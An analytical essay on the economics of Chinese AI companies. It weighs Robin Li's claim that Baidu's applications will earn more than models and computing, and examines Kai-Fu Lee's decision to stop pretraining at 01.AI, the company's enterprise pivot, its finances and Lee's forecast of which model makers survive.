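Investors did not like the results. Dow Jones' *Baidu Profit Misses as It Searches for New Growth Driver* (2026) reported that net profit was below the 1.65 billion yuan analysts had expected. Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell 5.8% the next day to HK$70.90, their lowest close in five years and 56% below their peak in January. At that price the company was worth about $25 billion, less than the $41 billion it held in cash and investments, although it also had debts.

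According to a Reuters report relayed by Phoenix Finance, Baidu's shares fell partly because some investors feared it was falling behind Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, in part because its Ernie models had gone without a major upgrade. This bears on Li's argument, because investors who believed that models were interchangeable would have had little reason to worry about the lack of an upgrade.

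### Li's reply in November 2026

Li acknowledged that the gains had been slow to arrive. At Baidu's conference on 12 November, he addressed why companies were spending more on tokens without earning more, a question he said many company heads were asking. Five days later in Shenzhen, at the CEO summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), he said companies were adopting AI applications more slowly than expected. Most had seen no meaningful gain in revenue or profit, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks* (2026), and AI could turn out to be a bubble if this did not change. Guan Cong's *李彦宏：企业要为AI重塑组织架构* (2026), in Caixin, reports him saying that there is a bubble if most companies that use AI see no growth in profit.

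He blamed the way companies were organised, and extended his factory comparison by saying that electricity had contributed little to GDP before the assembly line was invented. According to TechNode's *Baidu’s Robin Li says AI’s next phase is the “intelligent organization”* (2026), he wanted companies to organise work by task across job boundaries, write down what experienced employees know so that colleagues and AI agents can use it, and measure the result of each workflow to improve it.

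Baidu offered itself as an example. It said that the number of agents active each day inside the company had risen from about 5,000 to 37,000 in a year, and the number of tasks they completed each week from 84,000 to more than a million. That is an increase from about 17 to 27 tasks a week per agent. But task counts, like token counts, measure activity, and Li's complaint was that activity had gone up without profit.

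The sponsored article has examples closer to what a finance director would want. In Baidu's digital-presenter unit, a new graduate finished in one day a request that used to take five kinds of specialist at least ten days. Across the whole unit, delivery time fell by 28.8%, a much more informative figure because a showcase can be far from the average. A hotel group that tested a pricing agent saw room revenue rise 10% in the pilot hotels, but the article gives no figure for similar hotels without the agent, so a good season could explain part of the rise. At a factory where four robot arms cut metal together, planning a job took about 10 minutes instead of four to eight hours, but the factory had so far proved the whole process on only one workpiece.

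These cases make Li's explanation plausible. They can't show how common such gains are, because a company that sells AI chose them.

### What companies report gaining

The broadest evidence for Li's complaint is a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, as reported in the sponsored article. McKinsey questioned 1,719 people in 97 countries. About 80% said AI had made them more efficient at their own work, but only 37% said it had added to their company's operating profit. About a fifth said their company limited its use of AI because of running costs, especially the cost of tokens.

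Both percentages are self-reported. People can easily overestimate the time an assistant saves, and most employees don't know what contributed to their company's operating profit. Still, a gap of 43 percentage points is probably too large for poor guesses to explain.

There is better evidence for gains in individual work. The sponsored article cites a study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in which researchers compared the output of 5,172 customer-service workers at one company before and after they got an AI assistant. With the assistant, the workers resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the less experienced workers improved by about 30%.

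A gain like this may not increase profit. The company may have no other work for its employees to do in the time they save, or another part of the business may slow everything down. Yang Yuanqing, head of the computer maker Lenovo, told Li at the November conference that AI's demand forecasts were only first drafts and people still made the final decisions. Even a good forecast improves the business only if the purchasing, production and supply departments act on it together, which fits Li's account of motors in an old factory.

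Competition is a different obstacle, and reorganising doesn't remove it. Suppose an accounting firm uses AI to cut the work on an audit from ten hours to six. It keeps the saving if no other firm can do the same, but if every firm in town can, one will lower its fees to win clients and the rest will have to follow. A few years later, all the firms may be as profitable as before, while their clients pay much less. A survey of profits would then show no gain from AI, even though it had been very useful.

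Li's condition for a bubble is too strict. By his wording, McKinsey's 37% would nearly mean that a bubble already exists. But AI can be worth its cost to society even when most companies that use it see no rise in profit, provided that their customers gain. It becomes a bubble if the people who paid for the chips and data centres never earn their money back. That depends on whether AI's customers keep paying, and a company may keep paying for AI that adds nothing to its profit, because it would lose business without it.

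### Whether the value claim can still fail

Li's reply explains why the money had not arrived and still promises that it will. That can be reasonable. A hospital that buys a new records system may save nothing until it also changes how its wards work, so a lack of savings in the first month would not show that the system is worthless.

The reply fits almost any result, because profits from AI would show that applications are valuable, while a lack of profits would only show that companies hadn't reorganised enough. Li set no date and gave no way to tell in advance which companies had followed his advice.

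A survey published by the consultancy Deloitte in August 2026 found that only 15% of organisations had agents working together across departments on a large scale, according to the sponsored article. To test Li's explanation, researchers could follow those organisations for three years and compare their profits with those of companies that had only bought AI tools. They would have to account for each group's earlier profitability, because well-run companies tend to reorganise first. If the 15% gained no more than their earlier profitability would predict, that would be strong evidence against the explanation.

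Even a good result for Li would support only part of the value claim, because his reply is about companies that use AI, not the firms that sell it to them. In Shenzhen, Li described organisational capability as a layer of the industry above applications, according to Cailian Press (2026). If that capability is the scarce ingredient, most of the profit should go to companies that have it, whether or not they make software.

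His robotaxi example has the same difficulty. Li said that driverless cars were about ten times safer than human drivers. If he is right, much of their value goes to people who avoid being hurt, and Baidu can't charge them for it. 快马财媒 reports that fully driverless orders for Baidu's taxis in Shenzhen rose 170% in a quarter and that the Dubai fleet doubled, but neither figure measures whether rides are profitable.

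The reply therefore supports the claim that AI becomes useful through applications, which few people disputed, but offers little support for the claim that application makers will earn the most. Li relies for that on his forecast that applications will earn more than computing and tokens in the long run.

Baidu's accounts offer one way to test the forecast. Its cloud revenue is now about 3.2 times its revenue from applications. If cloud growth slowed to 20% a year and applications grew by 50% a year, applications would catch up in just over five years, but in late 2026 application revenue was not growing. Applications could pass cloud much sooner in profit, and may already have done so by the rough estimate above, but outsiders can't check this until Baidu publishes margins for each business.

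It may also be too early to judge a long-run forecast. Companies have to build data centres before anyone can run applications in them, so sellers of computing get paid first. Their revenue in 2026 reflects that year's shortage of computing. If companies build too many data centres, the price of computing will fall and application makers will benefit, as Li's argument requires. But the shortage had not eased by November, when Li himself said cloud computing prices were rising.

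### The money outside Baidu

Baidu is only one company, and perhaps an unlucky one, so its weak applications can't settle a claim about the whole industry.

Companies that sell access to models in China had combined revenue of 10.63 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, 889% more than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in the sponsored article. Token use rose by about 433% over the same period. If both figures are right, revenue per token rose by about 86%, which is surprising because Li's argument relies on models getting cheaper.

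The average price can rise even if every individual price falls. Video generation made up about a third of the revenue, and buyers may have moved from cheap text models to expensive video models. Customers may also have started paying for things that suppliers had given away the year before. The figures do show that model sellers took in far more money even as prices fell.

Selling models still brought in much less than renting out computing. The 10.63 billion yuan comes to about 5.3 billion a quarter for all sellers in China combined. Lu Siye (2026) reported for Blue Whale News that Baidu's cloud infrastructure line alone brought in 7.3 billion in the second quarter. That line includes some model sales, so the comparison is only a rough guide to scale.

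Fast-growing revenue also doesn't mean that model makers were profitable. Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, came second to Alibaba's cloud division in IDC's ranking of Chinese companies by revenue from renting out language models, ahead of ByteDance and Baidu, but it spent over four times its revenue on research and development in 2025. A model maker can sell each token for more than it costs to serve and still lose a lot of money, because it has to train the next model before the current one has earned back its cost.

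The American laboratory Anthropic shows how much companies will pay for a leading model. Its prospectus gives a net revenue retention rate of 900% for business customers at the end of September 2026, according to the blog post *企业AI的分水岭时刻，来了* (2026) by 松果财经. This means that the same group of customers was spending nine times as much as a year earlier. About 250 of them had each brought in more than $10 million over the past year, which would total at least $2.5 billion.

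This is hard to reconcile with the idea that buyers see models as interchangeable. Banks and drug companies do not usually increase their spending on a supplier ninefold if a much cheaper one would do. But these figures, too, are for revenue, and they don't show how much Anthropic kept after paying for computing and training. Some of the money will have gone to cloud companies, and through them to chip makers.

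Firms that sell applications built on other companies' models can lose money on heavy users. If a firm charges 100 yuan a month for an office agent, a light user might use 20 yuan worth of tokens and a heavy user 180. The firm makes money only if it has enough light users, finds a cheaper model, or charges by use. Cursor chose an open Chinese model for its coding service, which is one way to keep token costs down, but any rival can do the same. Token costs also rise when agents work longer on each request, even if the price per token has fallen.

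Baidu can earn from this without guessing which application or model will win. Its token marketplace lists more than 40 models, and customers made more than 50 million calls a day to them during its trial run. Baidu collects a service fee even when the buyer chooses a competitor's model. It is betting that customers will want to switch models often, as Li's argument implies. But it would earn the fee on tokens, a layer below the applications he recommends to others.

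Customers have reason to compare suppliers even when the model is identical. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the same tasks on Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash through several hosting companies. One took about 9 minutes and charged $0.48 per task, while another took about 49 minutes and charged $0.41. A customer-service agent can't take 49 minutes per task, so its owner will pay 17% more for the faster host. That host can earn the extra money without having trained the model or built the application.

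### Chatbots that belong to model makers

These comparisons require separating applications from models, which is difficult for the most popular AI products. ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, which own the four leading chatbots in QuestMobile's ranking, all train their own models. If Doubao, with its 419 million users, becomes profitable, Li can credit the application, but a model maker can reply that nobody would use Doubao if its model were poor.

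The value claim would look much stronger if every chatbot counted as an application, and much weaker if chatbot revenue counted as model revenue whenever the same company trained the model. Neither method shows what customers are paying for.

A fairer method is to value the chatbot's tokens at the price an outside company would charge for them. If a subscriber pays 100 yuan a month and uses tokens that would cost 60 yuan on the open market, the model earns 60 yuan and the application earns 40 to cover its other costs and its profit. By this method, a free chatbot with no advertising makes a loss as an application however many people use it, because it uses tokens that someone else would have paid for.

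## Kai-Fu Lee's decision to stop pretraining at 01.AI

By January 2025, Kai-Fu Lee was saying openly that a company the size of his start-up, 01.AI, could not keep training larger and larger models. Its revenue in 2024 was a little over 100 million yuan ($14 million). Baidu can afford to train models that lose money because it still earns billions of yuan a quarter from advertising, but 01.AI had no such income.

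### The Yi models

01.AI pretrained its first models, Yi-6B and Yi-34B (6 billion and 34 billion parameters), on 3.1 trillion tokens of Chinese and English text. *Yi* (2024) explains that the company chose the larger size so that a compressed version would fit on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. About 1 trillion tokens would have made the most efficient use of the training budget for a model that size. 01.AI used three times as many, accepting a higher training bill to get a small model that was good and cheap to run. The company therefore cared about the cost of use well before Lee gave up on large models.

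Yi-34B was roughly as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, its chat version scored 1110 in December 2023, against 1117 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1243 for GPT-4 Turbo. It beat GPT-4 on a set of Chinese exam questions, 81.4 to 69.9, but solved only 23% of the problems in a standard programming test, while GPT-4 solved 67%. The researchers acknowledged the gap and expected that "continuing to scale up model parameters" would produce stronger models.

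Yi-Lightning, released in October 2024, came much closer to the best American models. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token and so costs less to run. According to the *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), it entered Chatbot Arena in joint sixth place with a score of 1287, two points above OpenAI's May version of GPT-4o. It did less well on tests with fixed answers, matching the same GPT-4o in mathematics but trailing it slightly on hard science questions and clearly on programming (83.5 to 90.5) and following instructions (81.9 to 87.6).

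01.AI thought the difference came from tuning the model to please its own human assessors and paying less attention to test scores. Voters may also prefer answers that read well, even when they contain mistakes. Even so, ordinary users judged a company less than two years old to be about five months behind OpenAI, and it charged a thirtieth of GPT-4o's price. Lee's reason for giving up large models was therefore not that his engineers couldn't build good ones.

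### What 01.AI stopped, and when

Lee began moving away from large models before Yi-Lightning came out. In January 2025 he told the Chinese outlet LatePost that Yi-Large, which 01.AI had released the previous May, was neither fast nor cheap. Between May and June 2024 he dropped plans for a bigger successor, Yi-X-Large. By the third quarter he had decided to keep the company to smaller models, and he then opened talks with Alibaba, one of its main investors. Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025) has a translation of the interview.

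Lee sounded more confident in public at the time. TMTPost (2024) quoted him in October as saying that "financing and chips will not be a problem" for China's six leading model start-ups if they had the talent and the determination. Three months later, he cited limited chips and financing as reasons start-ups could not compete.

In mid-December 2024, 01.AI laid off its entire pretraining and infrastructure teams, including staff in Silicon Valley, according to the news site 36Kr, as cited by TechNode (2025). The infrastructure team kept thousands of chips working together. By the end of the month, the pretraining staff had offers from Tongyi, Alibaba's model group, and the infrastructure staff had offers from Alibaba Cloud. On 6 January, a rumour spread online that 01.AI had sold both teams to Alibaba.

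That evening, Lee denied that 01.AI was selling its pretraining team, infrastructure or computing resources, Wu and Lu (2025) reported for the news outlet Yicai. The next day he told 36Kr that the company had no chips to sell because it rented them from cloud providers, according to KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*.

But Lee confirmed much of the rest. Most of the training and infrastructure staff would join a new laboratory that 01.AI had set up with Alibaba Cloud, and would become Alibaba employees. He described it as a place for those who still dreamed of AGI. Alibaba would lead the laboratory and train giant models there, which 01.AI would use as "teacher models" to label data and generate material for training smaller ones. Lee would not say whether the staff could have stayed, or whether Alibaba had paid for anything beyond hiring them, though he said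 it had not bought the company's assets. His denial of a sale may well be accurate, but 01.AI had still lost most of the people who knew how to train a large model.

Lee also denied that 01.AI was leaving pretraining altogether. He said that a small team would keep training models no larger than Yi-Lightning, and that a second version of Yi-Lightning was under way. But he also said that no company should persist with pretraining once its models are no better than open ones. He believed Yi-Lightning was still better, given its price.

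DeepSeek-V3 had been out for less than two weeks when Lee said this, and R1 came out two weeks later. After the Spring Festival holiday, Chinese chief executives began asking for DeepSeek at their companies. On 17 March 2025, 01.AI launched a platform to help businesses use DeepSeek's models. The Decoder's *Kai-Fu Lee says OpenAI's Sam Altman "probably not sleeping well"* quotes Lee calling DeepSeek "our primary bet" and reports that 01.AI had given up training its own large language models.

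In January 2025, 01.AI gave up models larger than Yi-Lightning, and by March it was building on models that others had pretrained. In a Bloomberg interview that November, Lee said the company still did fine-tuning and continued training, which means feeding more text to a model that someone else has pretrained.

### Why a start-up could not earn the money back

Lee gave his reasons in several interviews between November 2024 and March 2025, which together contain the fullest version of the cost claim.

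A new model stays ahead only briefly. Yi-Lightning reached sixth place in the Arena in mid-October 2024, and DeepSeek released V3 ten weeks later. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek reported 59.1 for V3 and 01.AI had reported 50.9 for Yi-Lightning, although the companies ran the test differently. A start-up therefore has a few months to earn back what it spent on a model before customers have a better choice.

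In KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee on AI's next frontier*, Lee put the cost of training GPT-4 at $100 million and assumed each later generation would cost ten times as much, which would bring GPT-7 to $100 billion. He still believed that more computing power improved models, but with diminishing returns. In the LatePost interview, he gave the hypothetical example of a company that increased its chips from 100,000 to a million but might get only the value of 300,000.

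Meanwhile, the price of using a model was falling sharply. Lee said GPT-4 had cost $75 per million tokens at first, and some 18 months later Yi-Lightning cost 0.99 yuan ($0.14), about 500 times less. DeepSeek had helped start a price war in May 2024 by charging 1 yuan per million tokens for its V2 model. Alibaba's cloud business responded with cuts of up to 97%, and Baidu and Tencent followed (DW, 2025).

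DeepSeek then released a stronger model than Yi-Lightning for free. Customers who can download a good model for free will pay for another only if it is clearly better or cheaper to run. OpenAI could still sell a better model, but 01.AI's main selling point had been that Yi-Lightning was good for its price, and that was hard to sell against a free model.

Finally, a start-up has no other business to cover the loss. Lee said in March 2025 that pretraining a model made sense only for a company with "hundreds of millions of users". A company that spends $200 million a year on models needs an extra 50 cents a year from each user if it has 400 million users, but $200 from each if it has a million. The large companies were also spending far more than $200 million. LatePost's interviewer cited a report that ByteDance planned to put $7 billion into large models in 2025, more than China's leading model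 start-ups had raised combined.

The second of these steps is compatible with the fourth, even though DeepSeek had just trained a strong model for very little money. The cost of building the world's best model can rise while the cost of matching last year's best falls. A start-up in Lee's position couldn't afford to build the best model and couldn't charge much for one that only matched last year's.

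### One training run and a year of research

DeepSeek's published figures seem to contradict the cost claim, since a company with $14 million in revenue could pay for a $5.6 million training run. According to TechRadar, Lee said 01.AI had spent even less, training Yi-Lightning for $3 million on 2,000 GPUs. The model's technical report doesn't give a cost.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Yi-Lightning |
|---|---|---|
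| GPUs | 2,048 | 2,000 |
| GPU-hours | 2.788 million | 1.5 million (implied) |
| Cost | $5.6 million | $3 million |
| Time with every GPU in use | 57 days | 31 days |

The implied figure for Yi-Lightning is based on two guesses: that 01.AI paid $2 per GPU-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed, and that Lee's $3 million covered only computing. Still, a month of training is plausible for a model of this kind.

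DeepSeek's figure for computing time is credible too. The scaling formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) give about 2.5 million GPU-hours for a model of V3's size and training data. The dollar figure is less certain, because the same paper assumes a lower price for computing than DeepSeek does and puts the cost at $2.9 million.

The final training run is a small part of the work. Renting 2,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each costs $35 million a year. If the final run takes one month, the company still has to pay for the other eleven, when its researchers use the same GPUs to work out how to design the next model. The year's rent is nearly 12 times the cost of the final run and two and a half times 01.AI's 2024 revenue.

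01.AI could have returned rented chips between runs, but its researchers needed them for experiments. They tested various designs for the first Yi models before choosing a standard one, and later tried many weightings to settle the mix of text for Yi-Lightning. The Yi researchers also described regular failures during long runs, including crashed GPUs, faulty connections and sudden jumps in the model's error rate. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3's run had no irrecoverable jumps and never had to go back to an earlier version, so its $5.6 million price is for a run that went well, and it excludes the earlier experiments.

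When asked whether Moonshot AI had trained Kimi K2 Thinking for $4.6 million, Yang Zhilin, the company's head, said that this was not an official number and that training costs were hard to state because research and experiments made up "a major part" (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

Lee told Bloomberg in March 2025 that he estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending at $7 billion and that DeepSeek probably operated on 2% of that. This would be $140 million a year, or 25 times the cost of the final training run for DeepSeek's V3 model.

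Lee estimated that using 5,000 to 10,000 chips to train huge models would cost a start-up $200 million to $300 million a year. At $2 an hour per chip, the chips alone would cost $88 million to $175 million a year, so he was either assuming higher rents or including other costs. His estimate is 14 to 21 times 01.AI's 2024 revenue. He told LatePost that a company losing 5, 10 or 20 times its revenue would not survive its investors' questions.

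Selling more tokens would hardly have helped 01.AI because Yi-Lightning's price was so low, though Lee said the company did not lose money at that price. Baidu's Ernie handled 1.65 billion requests a day in December 2024. If 01.AI had won all of that traffic and each request had used 1,000 tokens, its revenue would have been $231,000 a day, or about $84 million a year, at $0.14 per million tokens. 01.AI would have had to pay for serving those requests before it could spend anything on research.

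These calculations make a strong case against 01.AI training giant models, but a weaker one against any start-up doing so. DeepSeek trained V3 without hundreds of millions of users. Its founder was willing to pay, as Lee acknowledged, and had said in 2024 that he did not care about the price war because his aim was AGI. Zhipu found stock-market investors who tolerated its heavy losses. A model maker needs someone willing to cover its losses for years, and a large user base is only one way to get that.

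Cost is also a weaker reason for giving up models of Yi-Lightning's size, which Lee still planned to train as of January. Keeping 2,000 GPUs for a year would have cost far less than his $200 million, and he expected revenue to grow several times over in 2025. Competition from DeepSeek's free models probably mattered more than the cost of training. 01.AI could perhaps have found $35 million, but it would have been hard to justify spending it on a model when customers could download DeepSeek's.

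### What 01.AI risked by stopping

A company that stops training models may lose its knowledge of how they work. LatePost's interviewer asked Lee whether 01.AI could keep its advantage in running models cheaply after its infrastructure team had gone to Alibaba. Lee answered that a small training and infrastructure team remained and that 01.AI could use the laboratory's technology. In March he added that training a model, tuning it and running it fast all took expertise, and that only companies with experience of large language models could run one fast.

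This is a reasonable answer for a year or two. Adapting a finished model takes different skills from pretraining one, as Cursor's coding service suggests. Continued training would also keep some of 01.AI's old skills in use. But the people who had learned most from building Yi were mostly at Alibaba, and those who remained would get out of practice at choosing a model's design and pretraining data.

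The decision also fits badly with what Lee had said weeks earlier. At a conference in late November 2024, he argued that 01.AI had to build its models, infrastructure and applications together, as Apple had done with the iPhone, because separate teams would get worse results. Within a month, most of the model and infrastructure teams were leaving. Lee had limited his argument to industries that had not yet standardised, so he could have argued that models had since become standard parts. But in January he still insisted that open models could not replace Yi-Lightning. His position was more consistent by March, when he told Bloomberg that foundation models had become a commodity.

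The second risk is depending on whoever trains the open models. Lee asked LatePost's interviewer whether someone has to build another Android before making a great phone app. He also argued that DeepSeek would last because its founder could fund it indefinitely.

DeepSeek can't take back what it has released under R1's licence, but it could decide not to release its next model openly, which would leave 01.AI's product relying on an outdated one. 01.AI's best protection is being able to switch models. In the company's transcript of the Bloomberg interview, Lee says in English that 01.AI would use DeepSeek "as our Windows kernel", meaning the core on which the rest of an operating system depends. The company's Chinese version, however, calls DeepSeek only one of its kernels. By early 2026, Lee was telling the Financial Times that 01.AI picked a suitable open model for each customer.

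Being able to switch suppliers protects 01.AI if one of them stops giving its models away, but not if they all do. Lee thought that unlikely, and described Chinese AI companies as a study group whose members publish their models and learn from one another's. He also said that their backers want a profit every quarter, which could just as easily become a reason to stop giving models away.

Alibaba invested in 01.AI, led their joint laboratory and hired much of 01.AI's staff, but it also sold models and cloud services to businesses. Lee called the arrangement a new kind of partnership between large and small companies, but he did not say what would happen if both companies wanted the same customer.

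The third objection is that anyone can download DeepSeek and install it for a client, so 01.AI had little to sell that other software firms did not. Lee answered that a company could do little with the model alone. A chief executive he knew had asked his staff what they used DeepSeek for, and they said fortune-telling. To make it useful, someone had to connect it to the company's databases and build tools for finance, personnel and customer service. Lee said that operating-system kernels had become a commodity while Windows still made Microsoft a great deal of money, and that 01.AI wanted to build the Windows of AI.

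Lee was right that the tools were missing, but other firms could build them too. 01.AI's platform launched without a stock of exclusive programs like the one that protects Windows from competitors. A customer that had connected its databases through 01.AI would find it troublesome to leave, but that only helps 01.AI keep the customers it already has.

Lee gave the Financial Times a different answer. 01.AI's consultants would help a client plan its use of AI for a fee that covered only their costs, and 01.AI would earn more only if the client's business improved. A firm that just installs software would be foolish to accept those terms, so by offering them 01.AI can show that it does more. But Microsoft can sell another copy of Windows at almost no cost, while 01.AI's consulting business needs more people for each new client. Lee also thought perhaps one company in a hundred was ready for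 this kind of work.

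## 01.AI since the decision and Lee's forecast of three survivors

Lee looked for the few companies that were ready, and by June 2026 he had met more than a hundred chief executives one to one within a year, about half of them outside China. He told 宋思杭 (2026) in *对话李开复*, an interview for the news site Huxiu, that between 10% and 15% of 01.AI's pitches ended in a sale. He preferred to deal with the person in charge because, he argued, an IT department can buy a tool but only the head of a company can change how it works.

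### From small firms to company heads

01.AI first responded to the DeepSeek shock with WanZhi, a standard platform mainly for small and medium-sized firms that came with DeepSeek's models already installed on the graphics processors (zhangxinyue, *AI Unicorn 01.AI Launches WanZhi Large Model Platform to Drive DeepSeek Adoption*, 2025). A year later the company was turning small orders away. It had stopped giving free advice before a sale and was pursuing government and industrial contracts worth around 100 million yuan each, according to 黄晓彬's *曾经最像“中国OpenAI”的公司，开始赚政府的钱* (2026). In September 2026 its public platform stopped offering model trials and the API services that let outside developers use its models, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026).

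Lee calls the main product "Boss AI". 01.AI fine-tunes a Chinese open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's, Alibaba's Qwen or Zhipu's GLM. It connects the model to data that the client's departments keep in separate places, so an executive can ask a question and see the figures immediately. The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* explains that the software runs on the client's own machines because large companies increasingly insist on keeping sensitive data in-house.

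01.AI teaches the model how a client works by building an ontology, a map of who reports to whom, which data matter and who makes which decisions. The version Lee uses at 01.AI processes meeting records, identifies key employees and flags who might resign. He describes his company as "the Palantir of China", after the American firm that sells data software to governments and large businesses.

Lee has named only a few customers. 01.AI supplies the city governments of Wuhan and Neijiang with a platform for building agents, and then promotes the platform to local firms. It has a joint venture with the Thai conglomerate CP Group to use AI on chicken farms. In Kazakhstan it is working with local partners on a Kazakh language model, AlemLLM, and a national education platform. Ten rural schools are testing the education platform, and the partners plan to extend it to 500 in 2027, according to 金融界's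 *杭州国资数亿元入局，李开复的零一万物加速冲刺IPO* (2026). The same article, which is very favourable to 01.AI, mentions an international energy company and a multinational insurer without naming them. Lee promises to improve his clients' financial statements, but neither this article nor 黄晓彬's gives any client's profit before and after working with 01.AI.

### What 01.AI's figures rest on

Much of what outsiders know about 01.AI's finances comes from interviews Lee gave in the summer of 2026 and from a speech he gave to his staff that May, which 宋思杭 published in *李开复内部讲话* (2026).

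| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | 250 million yuan ($35 million) | Audited, according to the company, which had published no annual results by July 2026 |
| Orders, 2025 | 500 million yuan | Company |
| Orders by May 2026 | More than 1.5 billion yuan | Company |
| Share of business outside China | About half | Lee |
| Employees | About 240 | Press reports |
| Wages per year | 200–300 million yuan | Industry estimate quoted by 黄晓彬 |

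01.AI's revenue was about two and a half times that of 2024. It was about a third of Zhipu's, but 01.AI no longer spent anywhere near as much on research.

宋思杭 writes in the introduction to the speech that 01.AI already had orders worth 1.5 billion yuan. But in the speech itself, Lee told staff that they had to win contracts worth 1.5 to 2 billion yuan that year, and in October 金融界 was still describing 1.5 billion as the target for 2026.

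Lee promised that 01.AI would break even in one quarter of 2027 and be the first Chinese company in "AI 2.0", his name for AI built on large models, to do so. He did not claim a profit. On the 2025 figures, wages alone would have used up most or all of the revenue. But if half of 1.5 billion yuan in orders became revenue in a year, the same share as in 2025, 01.AI would take in 750 million yuan. After wages, at least 450 million would be left for computing, equipment and other expenses.

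Breaking even is plausible on those assumptions. 黄晓彬 adds that nearly half the orders are annual subscriptions, which clients may renew. But he warns that government clients are slow to accept finished work and tend to ask for more as a project goes on. He also expects Lee's break-even figure to exclude the cost of share options. Lee announced 20 million new share options in the same speech.

01.AI already earned nearly all its revenue abroad in 2024, more than 100 million yuan, according to zhangxinyue. 信報's *IPO丨AI六小虎零一萬物謀明年香港上市* reports Lee's overseas "half" as half of revenue. If that was also true of 2025, foreign customers paid about 125 million yuan, at most a quarter more than the year before, and most of the growth came from China. Semafor's *Chinese startup founded by AI pioneer eyes potential IPO* (2026) reports that Lee does not expect to sell in the United States, where he thinks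 buyers are wary of Chinese software.

Investors may worry more about how much 01.AI depends on Lee, who is 65 and its chief salesman. In *一个AI时代的旧神，换个马甲就能赚钱？*, 二毛 (2026) argues that clients buy because they trust Lee, and that the company has not shown it can sell its products without him. 黄晓彬 counts at least six co-founders and senior executives who have left since 2023.

Lee answers that company heads have similar problems in every industry, so 01.AI can sell much of the same software again. He also says that turning a custom demonstration into a usable product now takes between a day and two months. If he is right, 01.AI's revenue per employee, about 1 million yuan in 2025, should rise quickly, whereas a flat figure as the company hires would mean that 01.AI is a consultancy.

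Some of this should become clear from 01.AI's prospectus. Lee plans to list the company in Hong Kong in 2027, after a private funding round, and it has been dismantling its offshore holding structure to prepare. On 28 October 2026, 01.AI signed an agreement with the city of Hangzhou and its Linping district, whose state-backed investors are putting in hundreds of millions of yuan. In return, the company will move its headquarters to Linping. These investors are risking their own money, but a city that gains a company's headquarters has reasons to invest besides expected profit.

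### Three survivors in China, four leaders in the United States

Days after launching WanZhi in March 2025, Lee expected just three models to survive in China, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025). He thought DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would ultimately dominate the Chinese market, and that the United States might have four leaders: xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. TechNode reported that he also saw investors in both countries moving from costly foundation models to applications.

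Surviving is very different from dominating, and Lee set no date for either. If he meant that only three Chinese developers would still be building models, he was wrong as of late 2026.

Investors kept several of the others going. Zhipu lost $271.1 million on revenue of $27.2 million in the first half of 2025, and still set out to raise $560 million at a valuation of $6.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). It listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, CGTN (2026) reported, and MiniMax listed the same month. By early March MiniMax's shares had risen more than 230% since their debut, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026). In July, however, the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported that MiniMax's shares had fallen by over 40% that year, while Zhipu's had risen more than sixfold.

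Moonshot AI had raised more than $1.2 billion in two rounds by February 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI startup StepFun reportedly plans Hong Kong IPO* (2026). In July the company was planning to list within six months at a valuation of $30 billion, The Next Web reported. 二毛 put its value at about 330 billion yuan that month, which is closer to $50 billion.

StepFun was also still building general models, though 二毛 thought its results were middling. In February, StepFun reportedly hoped to raise up to $500 million in Hong Kong, and The Standard reported in July that it would soon file for a listing.

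01.AI and Baichuan were the only two of the six tigers to leave the general race. Baichuan's founder, Wang Xiaochuan, turned to medical AI, a field he had said in 2024 that he wanted to enter. Several of the company's co-founders had left by March 2025, according to *Only DeepSeek, Alibaba, and ByteDance Will Survive AI Competition in China* (zhangxinyue, 2025).

Lee's forecast was more accurate if he meant that the three companies would dominate. In the QuestMobile ranking for September 2026, the three most-used chatbots in China belonged to ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek, the companies he had named. But Zhipu, which he had left off his list, came second in IDC's revenue ranking, and 01.AI now offers Zhipu's GLM to its clients.

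He was also wrong about investors, at least for a time. AI-related companies raised nearly HK$100 billion ($12.75 billion) by listing in Hong Kong between December 2025 and May 2026, about 55% of all money raised in new listings there, according to Xinhua's *AI-related IPOs raise nearly 100 bln HKD in Hong Kong* (2026). These companies included the model makers Zhipu and MiniMax, though not all of them make models.

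Lee's American list was a safer forecast, since all four companies were already well established. In October 2026, the best closed models on one widely used index came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Amazon and Meta, which he did not mention, were still releasing models.

### Moonshot and the cost of staying near the frontier

Moonshot is the hardest company to reconcile with Lee's forecast. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and released the weights in early November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December, Kimi, the leading open-weight model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

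Kimi also did well in ordinary use. The Agent Arena ranking uses real sessions to measure whether users confirm that a task is finished, whether they complain or have to correct the agent, and how often its commands fail. After more than 17,500 sessions, Kimi ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026).

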